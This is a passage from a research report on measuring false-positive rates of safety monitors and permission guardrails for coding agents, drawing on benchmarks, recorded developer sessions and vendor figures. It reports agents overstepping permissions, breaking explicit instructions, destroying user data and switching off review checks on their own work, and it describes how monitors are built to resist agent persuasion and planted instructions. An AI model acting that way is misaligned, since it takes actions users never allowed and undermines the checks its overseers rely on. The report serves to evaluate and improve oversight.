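The five existing systems blocked safe and dangerous commands at almost the same rate. Those with low false-positive rates had them because they blocked very few commands. The result for auto mode does not directly measure Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its judging model.

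Caper uses the same judging model but first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. It gives the model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed, and reverses them if the model blocks the command. Without this report, the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the script's code did not lower that figure.

Giving the model more of the conversation didn't help either. When it read only the command, it blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. It blocked every readable script and every compiled program among them, but only 3 of the 52 tasks that ran the same kinds of operation through "make", a standard build tool. The command contained no information about whether the operations were safe, so the verdict depended on how the researchers had packaged them.

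Many of these false positives therefore came from missing information, which a higher threshold would not have supplied. Running the command first supplies it, but only where the effects stay inside the sandbox. An agent can't undo restarting a real server or sending an email. The 102 pairs also come from only 13 small projects, so Caper's single false block is weaker evidence than the same result on 102 unrelated tasks would be.

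The false-block rate here also depends on what is counted. Wu and colleagues count a false block only if the system blocks the command that completes the task. By that measure, TS-Guard's rate is 8.8%, or nine of the 102 safe twins. But TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 177 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 tasks were dangerous, so at least 75 of those 177 were safe twins. The researchers did not label the other commands in those twins, but most were probably harmless, since the projects were small and the requests were harmless. The same calculation shows that Caper blocked a command in at least five safe twins, although only one counts as a false block.

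### Permissions that are hard to interpret

A monitor may correctly predict what an action will do and still misjudge whether the agent has permission. Jing and colleagues isolated this problem in their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation in two contexts where it is permitted and two where it is forbidden. In one scenario, an agent issues a refund on an employee's behalf. The amount and recipient stay the same, but the evidence of permission changes. For example, a colleague may have granted the employee authority to issue refunds, or withdrawn it. A monitor therefore can't do well by always blocking refunds or always allowing them.

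Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186 of them. After discussing the other 14, they overturned the majority label in three. The annotators had the complete policy and evidence, which someone reading a recording of a real session often would not have. If experts disagree about even a few cases in a hundred, their labels can easily distort an FPR below 1%.

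The researchers tested eight guardrail configurations on 80 lawful and 80 forbidden contexts. A guardrail is a monitor that decides whether an operation may run. Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judged all 160 correctly. Qwen3.5-9B, Granite Guardian and NeMo denied between 8 and 15 lawful requests. Qwen3Guard denied no lawful requests but allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Its developers designed it to detect harmful content, which has little to do with whether someone has permission to take an action such as issuing a refund.

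The benchmark's other track uses public examples from OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems for managing access rights. The software works out the correct answer from formal rules, so the labels don't depend on annotators. On this track, gpt-oss-safeguard denied 174 of 767 lawful requests, or 22.7%, though it had scored perfectly on the written scenarios. In one case, it denied a request from a user named Diana to view an expense she had submitted. It failed to connect the rule that made every submitter an editor with the rule that made every editor a viewer. Qwen3.5-27B denied only ten lawful requests.

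Adding a second reviewer can greatly increase false positives. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one forbidden request on this track. When Jing and colleagues also required gpt-oss-safeguard to approve each request, the two models together blocked that request but also rejected 171 lawful ones that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. An operator might accept this for bank transfers, but probably not for routine file access.

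Failed reviews accounted for most of the blocks in one experiment. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out the policy requirements, its findings and the evidence in a structured format, and only 10 of the 80 lawful requests went through. The model denied three, and the other 67 failed because its output was malformed. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 went through and the model denied nine.

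The share of lawful requests blocked therefore fell from 87.5% to 11.3%, even though the number of wrong denials tripled. They rose because the model now gave a usable verdict on every request. A developer who looked only at the 87.5% figure might have tried to make the model less cautious, although the main problem was the format.

Chance also had a large effect on the FPR. When the researchers asked the same model for a simple decision, with some randomness in its answers, it denied 23, 39 and 9 of the same 80 lawful requests in three runs, so the FPR ranged from 11% to 49%.

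AuthorizationPairs supplies enough evidence to settle nearly every case, but people often give agents vaguer instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, their benchmark of 128 requests. The tasks are to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services and remove stored files. Some requests name the exact target, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

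The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 111 were benign. Auto mode blocked 22 of the benign actions, an FPR of 19.8%. It allows edits inside the project folder without review, and its FPR on the 69 benign actions it reviewed was 31.9%.

Auto mode blocked 9.2% of benign actions in low-impact settings, such as a queue for development jobs, and 34.8% in high-impact settings, such as a production queue. Restarting services accounted for 13 of the 22 false blocks. Anthropic wants the monitor to catch honest mistakes, such as an agent treating a shared resource as if it were only for tests. That is a good reason to be stricter about production systems, but being stricter also causes more false alarms on legitimate production work.

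Some of these blocks are open to dispute. The benchmark treats an action as authorised if its target matches the ticket, owner and environment in the request. By that rule, the agent may cancel the stale job "that could use attention". A careful colleague might ask first, but a monitor that did so would be scored as raising a false positive. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The six disagreements all concerned file edits, so they have little bearing on the 31.9%.

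Ji and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. They attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's production figures to the difference in workload, and do not claim it shows that Anthropic's measurements were wrong.

### From hard cases to a rate in use

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard show how much a flag rate depends on which hard cases the tester collected. The model wrongly blocked none of the 80 lawful requests in the written scenarios, 22.7% of the lawful requests from access-control software, and 15.7% of the safe twins. The two studies gave it different instructions, which may explain part of the variation but not the gap between the first two figures, since both come from the same study. None of these figures is an estimate of the model's false-positive rate at a company that uses it.

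If testers know how common each kind of work is, they can calculate such an estimate with the weighted sum from earlier. Here is an invented example with three hard kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Flag rate | Share in use | Contribution to FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting production services | 20% | 1% | 0.20 points |
| Reading stored keys | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 points |
| Turning off a certificate check | 30% | 0.3% | 0.09 points |
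| Routine work | 0.05% | 98.2% | 0.05 points |
| Total | | 100% | about 0.39% |

The unweighted average FPR for the three hard kinds is 20%, about 50 times the estimated rate in use. Someone who mistook the 20% for the rate in use would reject a monitor that might be tolerable. A test with only routine work would underestimate the FPR at 0.05%.

Collecting hard cases reduces the amount of testing needed, because a random sample would consist mostly of routine actions that the monitor almost never flags. Suppose the tester runs the monitor on 400 cases of each hard kind and 10,000 routine actions. If the cases are independent and each kind's share of all actions is known exactly, the estimated false-positive rate is about as precise as one from 39,000 actions drawn at random.

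The shares have to come from logs of real agent use, and the FPR is sensitive to them. It would be about 0.73% if the three hard kinds were twice as common as in the table, and about 0.22% if they were half as common. Small logs give only a rough estimate of how common rare actions are. In 1,000 logged actions, the tester would expect to find about three with the certificate check turned off, and a count of three is consistent with a true share between about 0.06% and 0.9%.

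Counting kinds of work is still easier than judging every action. A script can search a large log for sudo or for options that turn off a certificate check, and a company could publish the totals without revealing any code. Ambiguous permission is harder to count because someone has to read the request and understand its context. A search would find restart commands, for example, but not how many of them followed a vague instruction.

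Reweighting also gives the wrong FPR if the collected cases are harder or tidier than typical ones. Researchers tend to write restarts that test the limits of a permission, but most production restarts may follow a clear instruction. If the monitor flagged only 5% of typical production restarts instead of 20%, the FPR in the example would fall from 0.39% to 0.24%. The tester can avoid this error by drawing the examples of each kind from real sessions, which requires more than a table of totals.

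A collection can also omit a kind of work that the monitor often flags by mistake, such as quoting old emails, because nobody thought of it. Suppose this work makes up 1% of the total and the monitor flags half of it. If the tester counted it as routine work but included no examples, the true FPR is about 0.89%, more than twice the estimate. Routine actions drawn from real sessions would probably include some examples, but those written by the tester might not.

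Developers can use hard cases to find and fix regressions in a guardrail without knowing how often such cases occur in real use. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and checking that every new version of the guardrail still allows them. In their tests, changes that allowed more lawful requests overall often blocked some that had previously gone through, including a $75 refund by an employee authorized to refund up to $100.

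## Recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents

Recordings of real sessions can show how common each kind of work is, which is needed to estimate a false-positive rate from hard cases. They also contain benign work that no researcher would have thought to write. For example, the security company Sophos found in its telemetry (activity data it collects from computers) that AI agents were setting off a detection rule it had written more than five years earlier to catch malicious PowerShell commands. The agents happened to format their commands in a similar way.

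Recordings can still give the wrong false-positive rate. They come only from developers who agree to share them, and the publishers remove private details. Some of the recorded actions also went beyond what the developer had allowed, so flagging them is not a false positive.

### How SWE-chat collects sessions

The sessions in *SWE-chat* come from open-source developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire.io. The tool saves a transcript of each agent session to a separate branch of the project's repository and links it to the code the developer committed. *SWE-chat* collects these transcripts from public GitHub repositories whose licences allow redistribution.

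*SWE-chat* began with about 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and about 2 million tool calls, from 707 repositories. Claude Code accounts for 69% of the sessions, down from 85% in the first release.

More than 45% of the tool calls are shell commands. Programs that connect to other machines, such as ssh and curl, make up 1.6% of all calls, or over 31,000. Attackers use the same programs, so testers can use these real examples to check how a monitor treats them.

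The developers interrupt 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's work on it. They push back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it failed. The 46% is approximate because a language model identified the pushback, and it was right about 79% of the time on 100 prompts that people had also labelled. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

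Permissions in these sessions are less clear than in a staged task. Some developers are what the researchers call "vague requesters", who leave most decisions to the agent. Others change the goal partway through, so an action that the first instruction allowed may later be unwanted. In one session, the user asked for an update to a README file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Blocking those commands would have been defensible because the user hadn't asked for them, even though they may have been harmless.

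### Sessions missing from the record

The dataset includes a session only if the developer commits its log, so it omits sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely. Recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The researchers estimate that the average would be 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero.

The false-positive rate could shift in a similar way. Abandoned sessions probably contain more failed commands and workarounds, which monitors tend to flag. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of benign actions in committed sessions and 1.5% in abandoned ones (both figures are invented). If a fifth of all benign actions occur in abandoned sessions, the true rate is 0.7%, but the rate measured on the recordings is 0.5%. Reweighting can't correct this error because the recordings contain no abandoned sessions to weight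 more heavily.

The developers are also unusual because they adopted a new tool early and work on public code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The sessions include no private company code, so repairs to production servers and work with customer data are probably rarer than they would be at a large company.

### How SWE-BENIGN selects 4,000 actions

*SWE-BENIGN* turns the first release of these recordings into a test for monitors. Each item is one action, with a pointer to the session history that a monitor would read before judging it.

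| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Session files in the source | 5,850 |
| Claude Code sessions that pass basic checks | 4,704 |
| Actions in those sessions | 287,882 |
| Eligible actions taken without permission prompts | 95,748 |
| Actions drawn at random | 6,000 |
| Actions left after a limit on prompt length | 5,877 |
| Actions in the dataset | 4,000 |

The largest cut comes from excluding sessions with permission prompts. Claude Code normally asks the developer before it takes certain actions, but developers can turn this off. *SWE-BENIGN* keeps only sessions where they did, because a monitor is then the only safeguard that can stop an action. This choice affects the result, since block rates differed by a factor of 1.81 between permission settings, even after adjusting for session length.

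The basic checks remove broken recordings, which could otherwise be counted as false positives. In 60 sessions, the result of a tool call appeared in the file before the call itself. One of the tested formats fails on such a recording, and the test counts a failed review as a block, so each failure would have added a false positive.

The histories are long, with a median prompt of about 121,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and one in ten above 313,000. The benign runs that Kucukkurt and Elasky staged average roughly 8,000. In a real session, the sentence that permits an action may therefore come a hundred thousand tokens before the action.

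Developers of monitors often shorten the history a monitor reads to save money and time. *SWE-BENIGN* provides the history in eight formats, with a median length of about 82,000 tokens in one and 16,000 in another. A monitor may wrongly block an action in the shorter format because the permission for it is missing, then allow the same action in the longer one. *SWE-BENIGN* is well suited to finding such differences because every format covers the same 4,000 actions.

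Claude Code can issue several tool calls in one response, but the recordings store them one by one. In 16% of the items, the history stops partway through a response, so the monitor doesn't see the later calls. If one of those calls explained the action, the monitor has less information than it would in live use.

### Two rates from 48 blocks

If a monitor blocks 48 of the 4,000 actions, it blocks 1.2% of the total, or 2.3% of the 2,110 actions that the fixed rules pass on to the judging model.

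The rate per reviewed action is more useful for comparing two judging models, because the fixed rules are the same for both. Of the reviewed actions, 2,051 are shell commands, 44 are edits and 15 create or overwrite files, so the 2.3% rate per reviewed action is close to a false-positive rate for shell commands alone. The 1.2% rate across all actions is more useful for predicting how often the monitor will interrupt an agent. The sessions in the source average about 61 actions, so a 1.2% rate would mean roughly 73 blocks per 100 sessions. *SWE-BENIGN* can't measure the share of sessions with at least one block, because it has only about four actions from each of its 986 sessions.

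The author estimates that the limit on prompt length lowers the block rate by 0.066 percentage points, or about 5% of the rate. The published figures imply a smaller effect, since removing 2% of actions whose block rate is one percentage point higher lowers the average by only about 0.02 points, less than 2% of the rate. A 5% reduction would require removing about 6% of the actions. The discrepancy may arise because an earlier version of the dataset overstated the length of many prompts and excluded more of them. Even the larger estimate amounts to fewer than three of the 48 blocks, and chance alone could easily change the count by seven.

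The small number of developers is a more serious limitation. Only 69 people supplied the 95,748 eligible actions. The most active supplied 18.9% of them, and the top five supplied 51%. By a standard measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), the sample is equivalent to one with at most 15 equally active developers. If a monitor wrongly blocked 5% of the most active developer's actions and 0.5% of everyone else's, its overall false-positive rate would be about 1.35%. It would be 0.5% if that developer had not installed the logging tool.

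One user's actions accounted for almost the entire apparent difference in how many actions two sets of fixed rules sent to the judging model. All the sampled actions with Windows-style folder names came from this user. When the author processed them on Linux, one set of rules accepted every file path as safe and the other sent every file edit to review. The difference disappeared when the author removed these actions.

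*SWE-BENIGN* warns that a block rate from its dataset is "not a deployed-traffic false-positive rate", and that the data don't support quoting any single rate as a monitor's FPR. It recommends using the dataset to compare monitors on the same actions and to collect their false positives for study. One contributor built the dataset, and it had only 26 downloads in a recent month, so few other people have had the chance to find mistakes. The contributor corrected a wrong sampling weight the day after building it.

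### What redaction changes

Before releasing *SWE-chat*, the researchers replaced personal names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials in the conversations with redaction markers. These markers appear before 57.9% of the actions in *SWE-BENIGN*.

Redaction markers could move the FPR either way. A monitor may treat "REDACTED" as a harmless placeholder when it would have treated the real key as suspicious in live use, or it may treat the marker as a sign that the agent is hiding something. Removing names can also remove evidence of permission. If a developer asks the agent to delete a colleague's old branches and the colleague's name is missing, the monitor can't check whose branches the agent is deleting.

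*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) makes a loose comparison between two collections of chat logs. At thresholds that each flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from the second collection, in which 28% of the prompts contained redaction markers. But 79% of the messages in the second collection were in English, compared with 46% in WildChat, so the markers may have had little to do with the increase.

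*SWE-BENIGN* recommends reporting results separately for histories with and without markers. But a difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret, because sessions that involve keys may include riskier work and longer histories are more likely to contain a marker. A tester could learn more by replacing each marker with an invented key in the right format and running the monitor again on the same action. Running both versions several times would show whether a changed verdict came from the marker or from randomness in the monitor.

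Redaction doesn't fully protect the developers. Nearly every item in *SWE-BENIGN* contains a folder path with a real username, and 3.5% contain an email address. The author therefore asks users not to publish the data. The request is reasonable, but it makes the dataset harder for outsiders to check.

### How often real agents overstep

*SWE-BENIGN* describes its actions as benign, but the field for recording whether an action was harmful is set to "unlabelled" throughout. The actions are called benign because they come from ordinary use, and some ordinary use is harmful.

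Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for unwanted behaviour in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*. The other 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with coding agents, and most of those took place in code editors rather than on the command line.

The researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. GPT-5.4 listed candidate episodes from each session. In a second pass, it checked whether the conversation supported each one and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 candidates. Two experts reviewed 200 of the kept episodes and judged 93% genuine.

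There were about 78 episodes per 100 sessions, with several in some sessions and none in many. If a session contained an episode, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% otherwise. Those two percentages imply that roughly 41% of sessions had at least one episode.

Most of the episodes are not something a monitor should block. In one, a developer asked for paginated results and the agent built infinite scrolling. The numbers in the table fall quickly as the definition becomes stricter. The categories overlap, and the rates per 100 sessions are calculated from the study's counts and percentages.

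| What happened | Share of episodes | Episodes per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted behaviour | 100% | 78 |
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 30 |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10.2% | 8 |
| Agent caused damage of any kind | 8.5% | 6.7 |
| Damage affected the project's state or outside systems | 1.9% | 1.5 |
| Damage was hard to reverse | 0.07% | 0.05 |

The instructions that agents broke were often about style, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation. The damage was usually broken code that the developer could repair, but some agents deployed the wrong page to a live site or committed work to the wrong branch. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent did something without the permission it needed. In one, the developer said the agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data.

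These counts are probably too low, because developers often fix a problem without mentioning it to the agent, and Tang and colleagues could not see those cases. They found more episodes per turn in code editors than on the command line (0.132 against 0.051), but a larger share of the command-line episodes involved agents breaking explicit instructions. *SWE-BENIGN* consists of Claude Code sessions, which Tang and colleagues count as command-line work.

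*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, another 2026 study, by the AI research organisation Transluce, counted cases whether or not the developer objected. It used Claude Opus 5 to look for sessions in which the agent weakened a review or safety check on its own work without permission, for example by switching off a required approval to merge its code. The study found severe cases in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions it judged. Almost half of these came from one user, possibly because that user had set unusually detailed review rules that the agent could break.

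### How overstepping inflates the false-positive rate

A test that treats all recorded work as benign counts every correct flag as a false positive. If c is the share of items that are actually harmful, then

apparent FPR = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR.

The size of the effect depends heavily on whether a test scores single actions or whole sessions. A session in the first release of *SWE-chat* has about 59 tool calls. If each of the severe sessions that Transluce found contained one harmful action, about 0.03% of all actions would be harmful. For a monitor that caught 80% of them, the apparent FPR per action would be less than 0.03 percentage points too high, which matters little unless the true rate is very low. But in a test that scores whole sessions, c would be 1.9%, and a monitor with the same 80% catch rate and a true FPR of 1% would appear to have an FPR of 2.5%.

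The error can also make the worse of two monitors score better. Here are two hypothetical monitors in a test where 1.9% of the sessions labelled benign contain real overstepping.

| | True FPR | TPR | Apparent FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 1.0% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Monitor B | 1.5% | 20% | 1.9% |

Monitor A catches four times as much overstepping and raises fewer false alarms, yet it looks worse. If a developer adjusted a monitor's instructions to lower its apparent FPR on such data, the change would partly work by making the monitor flag less misconduct.

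Contamination makes the measured FPR too high, while the missing sessions probably make it too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Why dropping suspicious sessions doesn't help

Discarding every session that looks suspicious removes harmless work that monitors are likely to flag, which is also the problem with screening staged runs.

Tang and colleagues' results show how much harmless work such a filter could remove. Their second pass rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 candidate episodes, or 46%. In about 15% of the rejected episodes (about 2,060), the model had flagged the agent for doing something that the developer hadn't requested but showed no sign of minding. In others, the model had flagged the way the agent worked, for example because it hadn't asked first. A monitor built on a similar model might well flag the same actions.

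Excluding every session in which the developer complained would discard even more of the data. In *SWE-chat*, developers push back after nearly half of their prompts, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. The remaining sessions would tend to be short ones that went smoothly.

A filter can distort the FPR even if it doesn't select messages by how suspicious they look. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) studied monitors that read messages between agents, and set one monitor's threshold to give an FPR of 5% on honest messages that had passed a novelty filter. At the same threshold, the FPR on the unfiltered messages was 14.06%.

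### Auditing the labels

A better approach is to keep all the sessions and mainly check the labels of actions that the monitor flagged, because errors in those labels affect the FPR most. Harmful actions that the monitor missed don't belong in the calculation, but removing a few from a total of 2,110 would barely change the rate.

Checking only the blocked actions also limits the effect of reviewers' mistakes. The two experts who checked episodes for Tang and colleagues initially disagreed on 6 of 200, or 3%. If reviewers mislabelled 3% of all 2,110 reviewed actions, they would make about 63 mistakes, more than the 48 blocks in the earlier example. At the same rate, they would mislabel only one or two of the 48 blocks.

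At least two people should independently review each flagged action. They should also review some unflagged actions, without knowing which were flagged, because otherwise they may defer to the monitor. When a tester compares several monitors, the reviewers need to examine every action that any monitor flagged. If they checked only one monitor's flags, its correct alarms would no longer count as false positives, but the other monitors' correct alarms still would.

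Reviewers should also read the rest of the session, even though a live monitor can't. A later complaint such as "I told you not to touch that server" is good evidence that the agent lacked permission. The absence of a complaint is weaker evidence that it had permission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a user who kept giving an agent work after it had repeatedly overridden the rules for merging code. The user may not have minded, or may not have noticed.

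Language models can reduce how much people have to read, but their instructions must be written carefully. Tang and colleagues gave their checking model eight descriptions of unsupported claims. When they removed the descriptions, the share of episodes the model accepted rose from 56% to 74%, and 27 of the 30 newly accepted episodes they inspected were wrong. Transluce had a second model make the best case that the behaviour was absent before it confirmed a severe finding. People should still make the final decision on flagged actions, since a reviewing model may share the monitor's blind spots.

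The developer often knows more than any reviewer about what the agent was allowed to do. A company that records its own sessions can ask her soon afterwards, while she still remembers. It should ask whether she had allowed the action, because she may be pleased with the result of something she never approved. Her answer is still imperfect evidence, since some users in Transluce's sample withdrew their own complaints, and a developer who gave a vague instruction may not know whether it covered the action.

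Some cases will remain disputed, and forcing each one into "benign" or "harmful" hides the uncertainty. Transluce's judge marks a case as a "tough call" when the arguments on both sides are about equally strong. A tester can do the same and report the FPR twice, once with the disputed cases counted as benign and once with them left out. Suppose reviewers decide that 30 of the 48 blocks were false positives and 8 were correct, and can't agree on the other 10. Among the roughly 2,100 reviewed actions, the FPR is then 1.9% with the disputed actions and 1.4% without them, compared with 2.3% before the audit. If one monitor beats another only when the disputed cases count as benign, the test doesn't show which is better.

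## False-positive figures from monitors in use

A company that runs a monitor on its own agents has logs of the real mix of benign activity, including the abandoned sessions and private code that public recordings lack, so it doesn't need developers to donate their sessions. It can also ask its staff what they allowed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from such traffic. Only Anthropic calls its figures false-positive rates, and its account leaves out several details that affect what they mean.

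### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with three checks, which Anthropic describes in order.

Fixed rules first allow tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and any commands the user has chosen always to allow. Auto mode ignores user rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command. The second check allows file edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

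In Anthropic's test, the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model. In the fast first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

In the build repair from the start of this report, the agent could open the configuration file without review, because reading a file changes nothing. The sudo command and the retry without a certificate check would both go to the monitor. The fast stage might well flag the retry. The slower stage should then find the developer's message allowing the retry and let it run.

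The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the monitor to approve its actions, and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Leaving out this text can also cause false positives. If the agent looks up the user's job number and then cancels that job, the monitor has no information about whether the agent found the number or made it up. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

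### The test on 10,000 tool calls

The 10,000 real tool calls in Anthropic's test came from its own employees. Anthropic measured misses on the 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company.

| | Benign calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
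| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage clears about 95% of the fast stage's false flags, but it also raises the share of real oversteps that the monitor misses from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

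If all 10,000 calls were benign, a 0.4% false-positive rate means about 40 false blocks. If the calls were also independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.3% to 0.5%, so sampling error is small unless a few employees or sessions accounted for most of the blocks. Three other uncertainties could matter more.

Anthropic doesn't say how it decided which calls were benign. If it assumed all the calls were benign, but 10 were oversteps and the monitor caught 8 of those, the true FPR would be about 0.32%. If Anthropic instead removed calls that looked suspicious, the true rate is probably higher than 0.4%.

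It is also unclear whether the 10,000 calls include those that fixed rules allow automatically. In *SWE-BENIGN*, about 53% of the calls reached the judging model. Assuming Anthropic's traffic was similar, the monitor blocked about 0.76% of the benign calls it reviewed if the 10,000 include all calls, or about 0.2% of all benign calls if they include only reviewed ones.

Finally, employees of an AI company may not work like its customers. Anthropic tuned the monitor on examples from its own internal testing. By default, the monitor trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, and treats a company's other servers and storage as external until someone lists them as trusted. Anthropic doesn't say which settings it used in the test. A customer who hasn't listed its internal servers could see more false blocks than Anthropic's staff did. Ji and colleagues found much higher rates in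 their permission tests, but they deliberately chose difficult requests, so their results don't settle whether customers see more false blocks.

Precision can't be calculated from these data. Anthropic collected the 52 oversteps separately, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so their number doesn't measure how common oversteps are. If 1 call in 1,000 were an overstep, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 0.4% would give a precision of about 17%.

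### From actions to sessions

An agent on a long task takes hundreds of actions, and a user notices blocks per session. If each benign action has a chance f of a false block, and the blocks are independent, the share of n-action sessions with at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action gives a 33% chance of blocking at least one action in a session of 100 benign actions. The fast stage alone, at 8.5%, would block at least one in almost every session of that length.

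But false blocks probably come in bunches, because a blocked agent may try something similar next and a vague request can cause trouble for a whole session. Fewer sessions then have any false blocks, but those sessions have more. The exact relation is

share of sessions with a false block = average false blocks per session / average false blocks per affected session.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a 100-action session has 0.4 false blocks on average. If each affected session has two false blocks, 20% of sessions are affected. If each has four, 10% are.

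*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, gives one of the few session-level figures. A team at Gusto, a software company, found that roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial, counting both correct and false blocks. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, which is Anthropic's figure, false blocks alone would produce that 10% in sessions of about 26 actions. The account doesn't give the length of Gusto's sessions, so the 10% can't be used to check Anthropic's figure. Vorwerck takes it as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. Establishing either point would require judging the individual denials, though one Gusto engineer did say that the blocks he had met made sense.

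Anthropic says a false block in auto mode usually leads to only one retry, because the blocked agent can try another route. OpenAI designed Codex similarly. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues give, the agent found another route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

This protection is weaker when false blocks come in bunches, because auto mode stops deciding for itself after three denials in a row and asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is present. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, fewer than one 100-action session in 100,000 would reach that limit by mistake. Bunching can be illustrated by assuming that after each false block, the agent's next attempt has a 50% chance of another, which is an invented and probably pessimistic figure. The overall FPR per action is 0.4% in every column of the table.

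| Actions in the session | Any false block, if independent | Any false block, if bunched | Three in a row, if bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 33% | 18% | 5% |
| 500 | 87% | 63% | 22% |

If the chance of a repeated block were 20% instead of 50%, about 1% of 100-action sessions would reach the limit. An operator who runs agents overnight should therefore measure how often one false block follows another, because the FPR per action doesn't measure this.

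A per-action false-positive rate must be converted to a per-trajectory rate before it can be compared with a detection rate counted per trajectory. OpenAI tested its Codex reviewer on difficult attacks from MonitoringBench and found that it would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the attack trajectories. The comparable figure for benign work is the share of benign trajectories with at least one rejected action. OpenAI doesn't report that share, only that the reviewer rejects about 0.07% of all actions. If those rejections were independent, about 7% of 100-action sessions would contain at least one, though some of the rejections may be correct.

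### Auto mode as the default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and small teams. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

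People became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The test environment was not their own, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. But it is hard to explain the whole gap that way, because real users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

The experiment measured only the true-positive rate. Every command that counted was dangerous, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If nearly all prompts are for benign actions, the 97% approval rate means that people's false-positive rate can't be much above 3%.

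Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

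These percentages leave out every session that Anthropic's systems did not flag, so they don't show how common serious harm is in either mode. The other 97.6% of flagged auto mode sessions can't all be assumed to be false alarms, since they may contain lesser harm or harm that the user requested. The comparison is also fair only if flagging is equally selective in both modes. If, for example, auto mode's denials made harmless sessions more likely to be flagged, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall without any improvement in safety. Anthropic reports that manual approval did worse at every severity level it tested, but this possible bias would affect all levels.

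The August post gives no new false-positive rate, although the monitor had changed considerably since the earlier test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor against the ones that succeeded. The share of all the attacks that the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. The monitor might have caught more attacks by blocking more of everything, and readers can't tell without a test on benign activity before and after the changes.

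Some of the changes should reduce false positives. The monitor now checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, so it can distinguish a routine upload from a leak. Other changes add false positives that Anthropic evidently considers acceptable. Anthropic designed the monitor never to approve sending secrets or code to an outside service, even if the user asks. A user who wants this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the user had the authority to share the file, the block is a false positive under the definition used here.

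### A thousand alerts from tens of millions of runs

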